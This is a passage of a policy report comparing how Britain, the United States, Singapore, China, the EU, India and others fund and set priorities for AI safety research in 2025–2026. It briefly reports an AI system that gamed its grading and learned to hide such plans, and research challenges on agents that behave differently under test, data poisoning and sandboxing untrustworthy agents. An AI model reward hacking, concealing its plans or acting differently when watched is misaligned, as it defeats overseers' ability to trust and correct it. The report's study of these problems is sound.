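Other grants extended existing work. LawZero was already building Scientist AI, and Silverstein and De Luca had already invented their optimiser. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. It concerns a way of instilling good behaviour partway through a model's training, on which OpenAI's alignment researchers had also published that March. The British grant may have made the study bigger or faster, but the subject was already attracting money and attention.

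Extra staff are easier to count than new ideas. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that its grant would pay five researchers to work full time for two years, but some of them might have studied AI safety anyway with other funding.

In *Grants*, UK AISI asked applicants to the Challenge Fund for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria included originality but no such condition. UK AISI also encouraged people rejected by the Challenge Fund or the Systemic Safety Grants to apply to the Alignment Project. Applicants had to list their most relevant previous work, which helped established researchers, although people who had never considered the subject were also welcome under the guidance.

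On this evidence, the project probably led to more new research by theorists from other fields than by organisations already devoted to AI safety. UK AISI could learn more by tracking the 41 teams it shortlisted but did not fund. If most of them did the research anyway, the grants made less difference than one would infer from the list of winners. The roughly 700 teams rejected at the first stage also matter, because each had at least spent time working out how its expertise might apply to alignment.

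### Companies as funders

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell the kind of AI systems that the project's researchers hope to make safer. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A researcher who wants another grant might avoid a project that could embarrass a funder, even if nobody asks them to. Over time, this could leave the field with more research that companies find useful than research they find awkward.

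In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI answers part of this concern by saying that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of projects the fund could afford. This assurance is believable for the first round, since OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helped administer the grant.

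The coalition as a whole had looser rules. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the British government could set their own terms. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI said it would depend on the project and the funder, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. NSF had been stricter with its private partners in 2023.

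UK AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but its published rules did not cover cases where a company paid for research on its own models. A rule that no company could delay or veto publication would have dealt with the worst case.

Bengio sat on the project's expert advisory board, and LawZero won a grant. According to UK AISI, the board guides the project's direction and research focus. That may not include choosing winners, but the institute did not explain in its announcement of the awards how it had handled his two roles.

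Companies can also influence the field by encouraging a division of labour. OpenAI argued that outsiders were especially valuable for conceptual and theoretical work, because research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power is often hard to do outside a company. The obstacles are real, but if funders planned around this division, they would leave most close study of the newest models to the companies that make them and to government testers. DSIT funds a useful exception, the ELLIS researchers' project on test awareness.

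### No second round in 2026

When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI had closed applications. It wrote on its web page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It did not explain the change there.

The delay matters most to the newcomers the project was meant to attract. An established safety group can turn to other funders when a grant ends, but a mathematician who has changed subject for a one-year project may have no other funding for the work and could reasonably return to their old subject. The grants could pay for part of a four-year PhD but not all of it, so a university that wanted to train new alignment researchers also needed other funding.

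### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is an arm's-length funder whose programme directors each choose a problem and then fund teams to solve it. David Dalrymple devised its Safeguarded AI programme around an idea he published with Bengio and others in 2024, which was to check AI systems against a mathematical model of the world.

This choice determines which specialists the programme needs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory, a branch of pure mathematics about structures and how they relate, and in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. Other teams work on how AI would fit into the organisations that use it.

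ARIA is further from ministers than UK AISI, which awarded its grants from inside a government department. But UK AISI's Alignment Project gave researchers more freedom to choose their approach. An economist, a physicist and a statistician could each bring their own theory of how to make AI safe, whereas applicants to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had to work within Dalrymple's.

Concentrating money in this way lets teams build parts that work together, which would be difficult for 60 separate projects. It also exposes them to the same risk, because much of the Safeguarded AI programme loses its purpose if nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model of the world. Bergemann and Morris's results, by contrast, would still be useful if debate failed. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project, so it has not relied entirely on Dalrymple's approach.

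## American research priorities before and after the change of government, 2025 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute could launch the Alignment Project with money from its own department and a few partners. The American science adviser, who directs OSTP, has no such fund. To get researchers working on a subject, the adviser has to persuade agencies to ask for money, and then Congress has to provide it. Michael Kratsios, who has held the post since March 2025, included AI safety subjects in his first budget memorandum and left them out of his second.

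### From a memorandum to a grant

The process begins with the annual memorandum on research priorities, which the director signs with the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Each agency then drafts a budget request. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the steps at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sends its request to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to fit the administration's priorities and passes it to OMB. The president sends a combined budget to Congress, where House and Senate committees write their own versions and then reconcile them. An agency can start a new programme and call for proposals only after the final law passes.

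OSTP also helps OMB review agencies' research budgets, according to NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). This gives OSTP's director a second chance to promote the priorities in the memorandum. Agencies need follow these priorities only "as appropriate", but they have good reason to do so because one of the memorandum's signatories decides how much funding to request for each agency.

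The July 2026 memorandum concerned fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, so researchers could not expect grants from the resulting budget before late 2027. Agencies normally submit their budget requests to OMB in September. Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, did not sign the previous memorandum until 23 September 2025, when most agencies should already have finished their requests. The 2025 memorandum, which favoured AI safety research, therefore probably had less influence on its intended budget than the 2026 memorandum, which omitted it.

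### The first changes of 2025

Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's OSTP director from October 2022, had led NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In August 2023 she and the budget director, Shalanda Young, told agencies to prioritize trustworthy AI that protects people's rights and safety. Under Prabhakar, OSTP published the 2023 update to the national AI research plan, which kept safety among its strategies. She treated discrimination and dangerous capabilities as parts of the same problem.

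On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a new cooperative research agreement to members of its AI safety consortium. NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted members to contribute, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped a request for tools to authenticate content and label synthetic media, although the international network of safety institutes had chosen synthetic content as its first joint subject four months earlier.

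NIST did not pay consortium members, so the new wording could not cut anyone's grant. It mattered more to academics deciding what work to offer the government. The agreement no longer covered unfair lending algorithms, for example, so someone who studied them might reasonably have spent their time elsewhere.

In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restructured the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, lists its tasks. The center would be companies' main government contact for AI testing and research, and would make voluntary agreements with them. It would test American and foreign systems and assess risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to help the United States dominate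 international AI standards.

Like the British government, the US government kept testing for dangerous capabilities when it removed "safety" from the center's name. By August 2026 the center had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also worked with UK AISI on a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) cites these publications as evidence of a working evaluation programme, but reports finding no public record of how other agencies used the results.

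### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its main AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. OSTP led the work. One of the plan's headings was "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

America's AI Action Plan observed that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so using it is risky in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA start a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness with US CAISI and NSF, that agencies invite academics to a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and that OSTP emphasise the same subjects in its next national AI research plan.

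At Bletchley, the British government had presented similar research as a way to protect the public from advanced AI. The Action Plan presented it mainly as a way to make AI dependable enough for soldiers and intelligence officers to use. The same experiment might serve either purpose, but the purpose affects which failures seem most urgent. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security, the center's researcher Caleb Withers welcomed the military interest and argued that security agencies should use their position as customers to create demand for systems they can understand and control.

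The plan also included an "evaluations ecosystem" for measuring AI systems' performance and reliability. US CAISI would check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The administration thus supported technical safety research while withdrawing support from much of the work on AI's social effects.

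OSTP was slow to produce the research plan. NSF asked the public for ideas in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan appeared. Sixteen months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still had an AI plan to deliver, apparently this one. Wilson Center researchers checked all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. They judged seven complete, 54 partly complete and nine in progress, and could not verify the remaining 33 from public information.

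### Two memoranda, ten months apart

In September 2025 Vought and Kratsios turned the Action Plan's subjects into budget priorities. Under basic AI research they asked for work on interpretability, controllability and steerability, meaning how readily people can direct a system's behaviour. They also wanted adversarially robust systems, which keep working properly when deliberately attacked, and better ways to evaluate AI systems' reliability, accuracy and robustness. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) quoted the safety items among the main AI priorities.

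In July 2026 Kratsios and Vought included none of these subjects. Most of what they wrote about AI concerned the Genesis Mission, which Trump had launched in November 2025. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

Kratsios and Vought told agencies to treat the mission as a central research priority and to explain in their budget submissions how they would support it. They said agencies should fund scientific models, such as one trained to simulate nuclear fusion, and encourage researchers to share data that laboratories usually throw away, including the results of failed experiments. More ambitiously, they wanted automated laboratories in which AI systems propose an experiment, carry it out, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

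These changes do not necessarily mean that the White House had turned against safety research. Kratsios and Vought also dropped new AI architectures and methods that need less data from the previous year's list, and both have more to do with making AI capable than making it safe. They no longer listed basic AI research as a separate priority. Their new list for mathematics and computer science did include statistics, the mathematics of control and ways of measuring uncertainty. Some safety researchers use all of these, so an official who wanted to support a theorist working on alignment could still find a suitable heading.

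The omission is harder to defend for the automated laboratories. An AI system that runs chemistry experiments without supervision could do physical damage if it pursued the wrong goal or followed an attacker's instructions. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to build such laboratories but did not prioritize research on how to contain them.

### Whether companies will pay for safety research

Kratsios and Vought wrote that the Genesis Mission was meant to put scientists ahead in using AI, not to crowd into subjects "where private capital is already abundant". They did not say which subjects they meant or why they had left out interpretability. Still, this principle is the most plausible explanation for the omission, and there is a good argument for it.

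The administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research across the government in fiscal year 2026. Amazon alone spent more than that on buildings and equipment in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ many of the leading safety researchers and have models that outsiders cannot study. If NSF offers grants on a subject these companies already study, it may pay for a result that would have appeared anyway, or compete with them for the same few specialists.

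Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models safe. A bank will not let an AI agent move money if the agent sometimes ignores instructions. But no company has much reason to collect thousands of failed experiments from university chemists, although a shared collection could help the whole field. A million dollars for that dataset might well produce more new science than another million for interpretability.

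But companies' total spending does not show what safety research they leave undone. A company that cares only about profit will stop funding safety research when any more would cost more than it earned. It will not count the benefits to its competitors' customers or to the public. A reliable way to tell when a model is hiding a dangerous ability, for example, could protect people from every company's models. The company that paid to discover it would receive only a small part of the benefit, and might have to delay its own next product. It has even less reason to pay for research that could show its tests are inadequate.

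Potential accidents widen the gap. If a company's model helped someone cause a disaster, the damage could far exceed what the company could pay. Its owners would then bear only part of the cost of doing too little research.

Kratsios and Vought accept the economic reasoning behind this reply. Elsewhere in the memorandum, they wrote that the government's advantage lies in research whose benefits are distant, widely shared and hard to turn into profit. The task force behind the 2016 research plan had started from much the same idea and included safety in such research. The officials running the research programme that the Action Plan had requested did the same in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published a month before the second memorandum. They wrote that problems in interpretability, control and robustness "lack immediate commercial payoff" when they arise from national security needs, and are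 therefore "underfunded and under-explored".

The private capital argument applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. Companies will probably keep paying for ways to monitor coding agents, because customers want them. They have much less reason to fund tests that would let a customer compare their products with a rival's, or mathematics that may take ten years to become useful. Interpretability is a mixed case, because companies support large teams and publish many of their findings, but outsiders also need methods for checking what a company reports about its own model. The argument justifies being selective about grants in these fields, but not leaving all of them off the list.

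### What happened to the money

Neither memorandum changed a budget directly. Official figures do not show how much the government spends on AI safety, because NSTC puts AI in a single category that includes security and evaluation as well as research on making AI more capable. The available evidence comes from individual agencies and programmes.

The administration wanted to expand model testing at NIST while cutting the agency's laboratory budget. Gates and Szakal reported in June 2026 that the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise US CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House committee's version gave the laboratories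 slightly less than the administration requested. Congress had not yet agreed on a final budget.

The administration proposed cutting NSF's 2027 budget by more than half, but it had requested a similar cut the year before and Congress had refused. A proposed cut is therefore poor evidence of what researchers will eventually receive, though it can still discourage a university from hiring.

NSF's large new AI projects fit the Genesis Mission better than the Action Plan's section on interpretability. The Wilson Center reports that NSF is putting $380 million into a national network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. The House Science Committee says NSF is also contributing $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, to a set of open AI models for science. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the safety programme that NSF opened in 2023, had a planned budget of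 $20 million over two years, which is less than NSF as a whole spends in an average day.

Some of the money for science may help safety researchers anyway. Academics who study a model's internal workings need a copy of the model and enough computing power to run it. The open models should provide the copy, and NSF's National AI Research Resource, which lends out computers, data and software from government and industry, can help with the computing power. The Wilson Center counts more than 600 research teams that have used the resource. They could do so without a White House memorandum that mentioned interpretability, but they needed a research question and, in most cases, a salary from another source.

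### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge with US CAISI to carry out the Action Plan's recommendation. It is the clearest sign that the government had not abandoned AI safety research. DARPA's guide for university researchers describes 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

For interpretability, the organisers want methods that identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision. Many existing methods find only features that correlate with the decision. Another challenge is to find the mistake when an AI agent fails after a long series of actions. Investigators might have to do this from the agent's behaviour alone, without access to the model's internal workings.

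DARPA defines control broadly, as building systems that reliably carry out what people intend, so the term includes much of what British funders call alignment. One challenge is to design secure "sandboxes" that limit what an untrustworthy agent can do. The organisers give the example of an AI scientist that begins to behave dangerously, the problem Kratsios and Vought did not address. They also want tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use, even if the agent can recognise a test and behave differently. The Alignment Project funded researchers in Tübingen to study that ability.

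One of the robustness challenges is training data that an attacker has secretly altered. Developers cannot check everything in a dataset collected from the internet, and a few malicious files may be enough to plant a hidden weakness, so the organisers ask for ways to limit the damage when some of the data is bad.

Companies and security agencies chose most of these subjects. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies agreed on the challenges with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Other officials attended, and the organisers also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. University researchers could propose their own methods but had to apply them to the selected problems.

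Universities were keen to take part. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page records nearly 130 responses to its request for information. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and brought the programme to people who might not normally look for defence funding.

AI Forge's rules suit some researchers better than others. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, explains in *About AI Forge* that each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. A university with ten suitable research groups must therefore choose among them before the government sees any of their ideas. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the teams present their proposals. The Alignment Project, by contrast, took applications from 42 countries.

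In the first round, winning teams could each receive up to $1.5 million for 12-month projects. Beyond that money, they would get cloud access to frontier models and computing power, which would remove one of the main obstacles for academics. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, argued in the DARPA announcement that some research needs both a company's computing power and a university's sustained attention. The teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences so that researchers elsewhere can build on it.

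A one-year AI Forge award is short for research that the organisers call foundational. In the July 2026 memorandum, Kratsios and Vought recommended more grants of at least five years for ambitious projects, though they also wanted quick grants for exploring new ideas. The AI Forge awards may suit teams testing whether an existing interpretability method works on a larger model, but a team that had to invent a new method would need another award.

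In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions for the programme but no active projects. The programme had given researchers a reason to write proposals but had not yet produced findings. Its eventual size was uncertain, but a dozen awards at the maximum amount would cost $18 million, close to the planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

### Security officials and science officials

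On 18 August 2026, four weeks after the second memorandum, the White House released a strategy for science and technology in national security. Congress requires the OSTP director to submit such a document after each national security strategy. Willrich (2026) noted in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* that no administration had published one under this title since 1995.

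Interpretability reappeared in an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which lists technologies that are or may become critical to American security. The list's 12 subfields of AI and autonomy include "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". OSTP told agencies to give the listed technologies dedicated attention in their research. It provided no money for this, and described the strategy as consistent with the July memorandum, which still set the budget priorities for 2028. A Pentagon official could cite the list to justify an interpretability project, but it was less useful to an NSF official planning an ordinary civilian grant.

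The main text treats AI chiefly as a source of military advantage. OSTP made AI and autonomy one of three battlefield priorities, alongside undersea and space technology. The threats in the White House's opening account come mostly from foreign states that invest in weapons, steal American technology or disrupt supply chains. OSTP acknowledged that military uses of advanced technology leave people less time to make decisions, and that the consequences of some fast-moving technologies are very uncertain. OSTP's answer to that uncertainty, according to Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026), is for the United States to lead in developing those technologies. According to Willrich, OSTP ruled out halting technological progress as a way to become more resilient.

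On this view, an AI system that misinterprets its orders or is compromised by an attacker is a risk because the country could lose a battle or have its secrets exposed. That is a good reason to study control, but it does less to encourage researchers to ask whether some systems would be too dangerous for anyone, including the United States, to build.

Security officials had already gained a larger role in June. Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to make sure the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon, the director of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. They also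 had to agree on standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Two of the words in Trump's directive closely match subjects that Kratsios left out of the civilian research priorities the following month.

The same month, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies, while members of Congress criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Officials may need secrecy to avoid helping attackers, but academics without security clearance cannot check the measures for mistakes and can do little to improve them.

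Science officials still help set the research agenda, and the military has not replaced them. OSTP led the Action Plan and issued the August strategy, Kratsios signed both budget memoranda, and NSF helped design AI Forge. But science officials now give different reasons for safety research and expect different people to use the results. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists for AI Forge, 11 are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and US CAISI.

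Security agencies now have more influence than science agencies over which interpretability and control questions American academics get funding to answer. AI Forge has a suitable challenge for researchers studying whether a drone's software will obey its operator, but not for those studying how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. The most obvious funder for the latter is NSF, which may have less money to give.

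## How Singapore, China, India, the European Union and others set priorities, 2024 to 2026

Britain and the United States have influenced AI safety research mainly by hiring researchers, awarding grants and arranging access to unreleased models. Most other governments have less money for this, and few have a frontier developer at home whose models they could ask to test. Some have brought scientists together to agree on a list of questions. Others have passed laws requiring companies to test their models, or have used their position as customers.

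### Singapore convenes the scientists

In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries at a conference on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting priorities and the process behind them.

A planning committee of eight academics wrote the first draft. Dawn Song and Stuart Russell came from Berkeley, Max Tegmark from MIT, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Tegan Maharaj and Yoshua Bengio from Mila in Montréal. The committee started from the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report and added research priorities from UK AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academics. All the participants received the draft, and the committee revised it several times in response to their comments,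 looking for points most of them agreed on. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

The contributors included employees of the main American AI companies, staff from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and an official from the EU's AI Office. Most of the Chinese contributors worked at universities or state-backed laboratories. The list includes nobody from the American safety institute. Everyone took part as an individual, which let Chinese and American scientists endorse the same questions without committing their governments to anything.

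Song and colleagues concentrated on technical research on general-purpose AI, leaving out policy research, and divided the work into development, risk assessment and control. Development means building a system that does what people intend. One difficulty is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. In a case they cite, an AI system wrote "let's hack" and exploited flaws in how its programming work was graded. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers therefore need ways to find the loopholes in a goal before they train a model to pursue it.

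Risk assessment means measuring how likely a harm is and how severe it could be. One open question is how an outside auditor can test a model thoroughly when its developer wants to keep the model secret. Ideally, the auditor would have no direct access to the numbers that make up the model, and the developer would not learn exactly which tests the auditor ran, so it could not prepare the model for them.

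Control means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when it misbehaves. Some researchers hope to use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, perhaps in a chain where each model oversees a slightly more capable one. Song and colleagues wanted researchers to estimate how likely such a chain is to work.

They also looked for subjects on which competitors would gain by sharing results. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. Similarly, a country that learns criminals anywhere could misuse a new model may want to warn other countries. It would have more reason to keep secret the method it used if that method could draw out further dangerous abilities from a model. Lara Thurnherr had made much the same distinction when advising the British and American institutes on what to share.

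Convening scientists costs little and can include people whom no single government would fund, but the result depends partly on who writes the first draft. The Singapore list includes the mathematical guarantees of safety that Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had proposed together, and Bengio's Scientist AI. It also warns that current methods cannot provide strong guarantees for frontier models. Like the report it built on, the list is too broad to help a funder choose between subjects, though its breadth also limits any bias.

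At home, too, Singapore publishes methods and lets companies decide whether to use them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that Singapore's official testing guides cover many kinds of attack on AI systems but are not binding. The government's only firm commitment was to test frontier models itself.

### China's laboratories and regulators

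In China, the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission has set the overall direction of national research since 2023, and the science ministry carries out its decisions. The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds academics' basic research through grants.

China has a network of institutions working on frontier AI safety, whereas Britain has one government institute. In February 2025 several of them, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has published a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks.

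The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites these tests and this framework, along with the Singapore Consensus, as academic work that gives researchers and policymakers shared terms. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who helped lead the project, had both contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

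The project considered crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems the most pressing risks. It said catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that nobody yet understood well what might trigger them. It nevertheless urged caution over research that could lead to superintelligence until developers had shown that they could keep it safe and controllable. It also called for countries to cooperate on "superalignment", which means aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

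The contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, the model developer MiniMax and state telecommunications companies. The writers stressed that their conclusions did not represent any country's position. The report is therefore better evidence of what Chinese researchers and companies were willing to say together than of what the science ministry would fund.

Chinese regulators have been more specific. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies have issued rules for generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and, in May 2026, AI agents. Such rules can create work for researchers even when no ministry has commissioned a study. For example, a company that must label synthetic video needs labels that survive editing.

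### European law and the demand for tests

The European Union's AI Act ties research to legal duties more closely. Since August 2025 it has imposed obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and the law provides for fines.

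The state of the art changes as researchers improve their methods. If a university group develops a better way to detect a dangerous ability, companies may in time have to use it to comply with the law, even without new legislation.

So far, the law has created demand for tests faster than scientists have agreed on them. Schwab and colleagues reported that Europe still had no harmonised technical standard for general-purpose models. The most detailed guidance is a 2025 code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. It covers risks including major accidents, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and it calls for human uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

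The AI Act does not require companies to use outside testers, so they may give much of the new work to their own staff. Academics will benefit only if companies adopt their methods or the EU itself pays for research. The Commission has promised to fund a European evaluation capacity by 2027.

Researchers disagree about how far the effects will spread beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for its European customers. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that signatories would find it expensive to build a separate model for each market, so the European tests would become a global baseline.

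Eleven jurisdictions in the survey had an evaluation body, but only the EU's, the AI Office, could act on what it found. UK AISI, for example, can show a developer how to break a model's safeguards but cannot order the developer to fix them. A company has good reason to challenge a weak method when a test can lead to a fine, so the AI Office needs tests that independent scientists can repeat and defend, which is a different priority from finding new dangers quickly.

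South Korea also has a binding law on AI evaluation that applies to developers. But its risk assessment rules mention subjects such as public health, critical infrastructure and financial stability, and don't mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Korean companies therefore have less legal reason than European ones to study those dangers.

### Governments as customers

Japan and the Australian state of New South Wales have created demand for testing through their own use of AI. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, suppliers must meet testing requirements set out in check sheets. The government verifies systems before release and again after a major update to the model. In an interview, a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force.

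New South Wales requires its agencies to assess AI systems using a framework that includes unusually direct questions about alignment. Officials must consider whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. Researchers at frontier laboratories still find these properties hard to measure. An official choosing software for a transport department needs a simpler test, which few researchers would have much reason to develop without this requirement.

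### India's science adviser and safety institute

India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, wrote the preface to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) and formally unveiled them on 5 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's news service. A committee appointed in July by the electronics and information technology ministry drafted the guidelines.

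The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, and an expert panel to advise it on technology and policy. The law firm JSA (2025) reported that the Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the group. Chairing it would give him continuing influence over which risks the government treated as important, though the electronics ministry would still run the main AI programme.

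The committee wanted much of the research to provide evidence about India. It recommended classifying risks in a way that reflected the country's social and economic conditions, and creating a national database of AI incidents to inform that classification. Regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases in a common format. Organisations would be able to report incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The committee was particularly concerned about deepfakes that target women and recommendation algorithms that hold children's attention at the expense of their well-being. A good database would let researchers study how often such harms occur and why.

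The *India AI Governance Guidelines* also call for benchmarks for fairness, cybersecurity and content authentication, and for research on how AI might develop. The guidelines would let companies test new products in regulatory sandboxes with some legal immunity, provided they publish what they tested and what risks they observed. Outside researchers could then examine the evidence, which they cannot always do when a safety institute tests a model privately.

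Another priority was "techno-legal" tools, which build legal requirements into software. For example, a system could handle people's consent before a developer trained a model on their data. The committee acknowledged that protecting privacy this way might make the model perform worse, a concrete problem for computer scientists to work on.

The committee also took loss of control seriously. It wanted people to be able to review and override AI systems at critical points, and it wanted automatic circuit breakers where people would be too slow, as in high-speed trading. These are practical safeguards for particular uses of AI, whereas British alignment researchers were trying to prove that a model would be honest in general.

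The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, set up India's AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems. In January 2025 the government described the institute as a hub for projects carried out by universities, research bodies and companies. Canada also leaves part of its institute's research to academics, but an outside organisation, CIFAR, runs that part.

In November 2025 the electronics ministry's most senior official wrote in the guidelines that the institute already existed. Eleven months later, Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that other countries would otherwise define AI safety for the developing world. The institute may still have done some work, since people can easily overlook a body spread across many universities. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation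 talks* (2026), Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained more specifically that India lacked its own AI benchmarks, which the guidelines had asked for.

### Two comparisons of countries

Two reports in 2026 tried to compare such arrangements systematically. In August, Schwab and four colleagues from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the think tank The Future Society published a survey of 20 "middle powers", which they defined as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use frontier models. These included Britain, the EU, India, Japan and Kenya. The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills dated no later than 30 July, and recorded each document's requirements for risk assessment, evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents, along with any prohibitions.

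Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU provision. Ninety provisions involved self-assessment, and thirty allowed an independent third party to do the evaluation. Human uplift tests appeared only in the EU's code and in UK AISI's description of its methods.

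Most provisions named a type of test without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure. Lawmakers could write more precise rules, but a pass mark is hard to justify when scientists have not established what a test score means for real use. The survey therefore shows where laws are weak and where further research would help legislators.

Schwab and colleagues compared what documents required and did not check whether anyone complied. They also left out defence and national security. As they acknowledge, they based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU covered those categories most completely.

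The World Internet Conference's November report compared the readiness of 24 countries, including the United States and China, to manage frontier AI risks. It graded each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators, using public information available by the end of August. It described an S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

| What the writers looked for | Approximate share of countries graded S or A |
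|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | Two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | A quarter |
| Controls on deploying AI systems | A fifth |

To get an S in safety research, a country needed a national research body or programme, dedicated government funding, an official method of assessing risk and a recent national research report. An A required the body or programme, the report, and either the funding or the method. A country whose universities published excellent safety papers, but whose government had done none of these things, could get no more than a C. The indicator therefore reflects state involvement much more than the strength of independent academic research.

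The assessment covered whether dedicated funding existed, not how much, so a country spending a few hundred thousand pounds could meet this criterion as easily as Britain. High-income countries did better overall, but the writers declined to calculate total scores or rank countries. Some contributors worked for organisations whose tests or safety reports could count towards a grade. Publishing the criteria in detail lets others check for favouritism.

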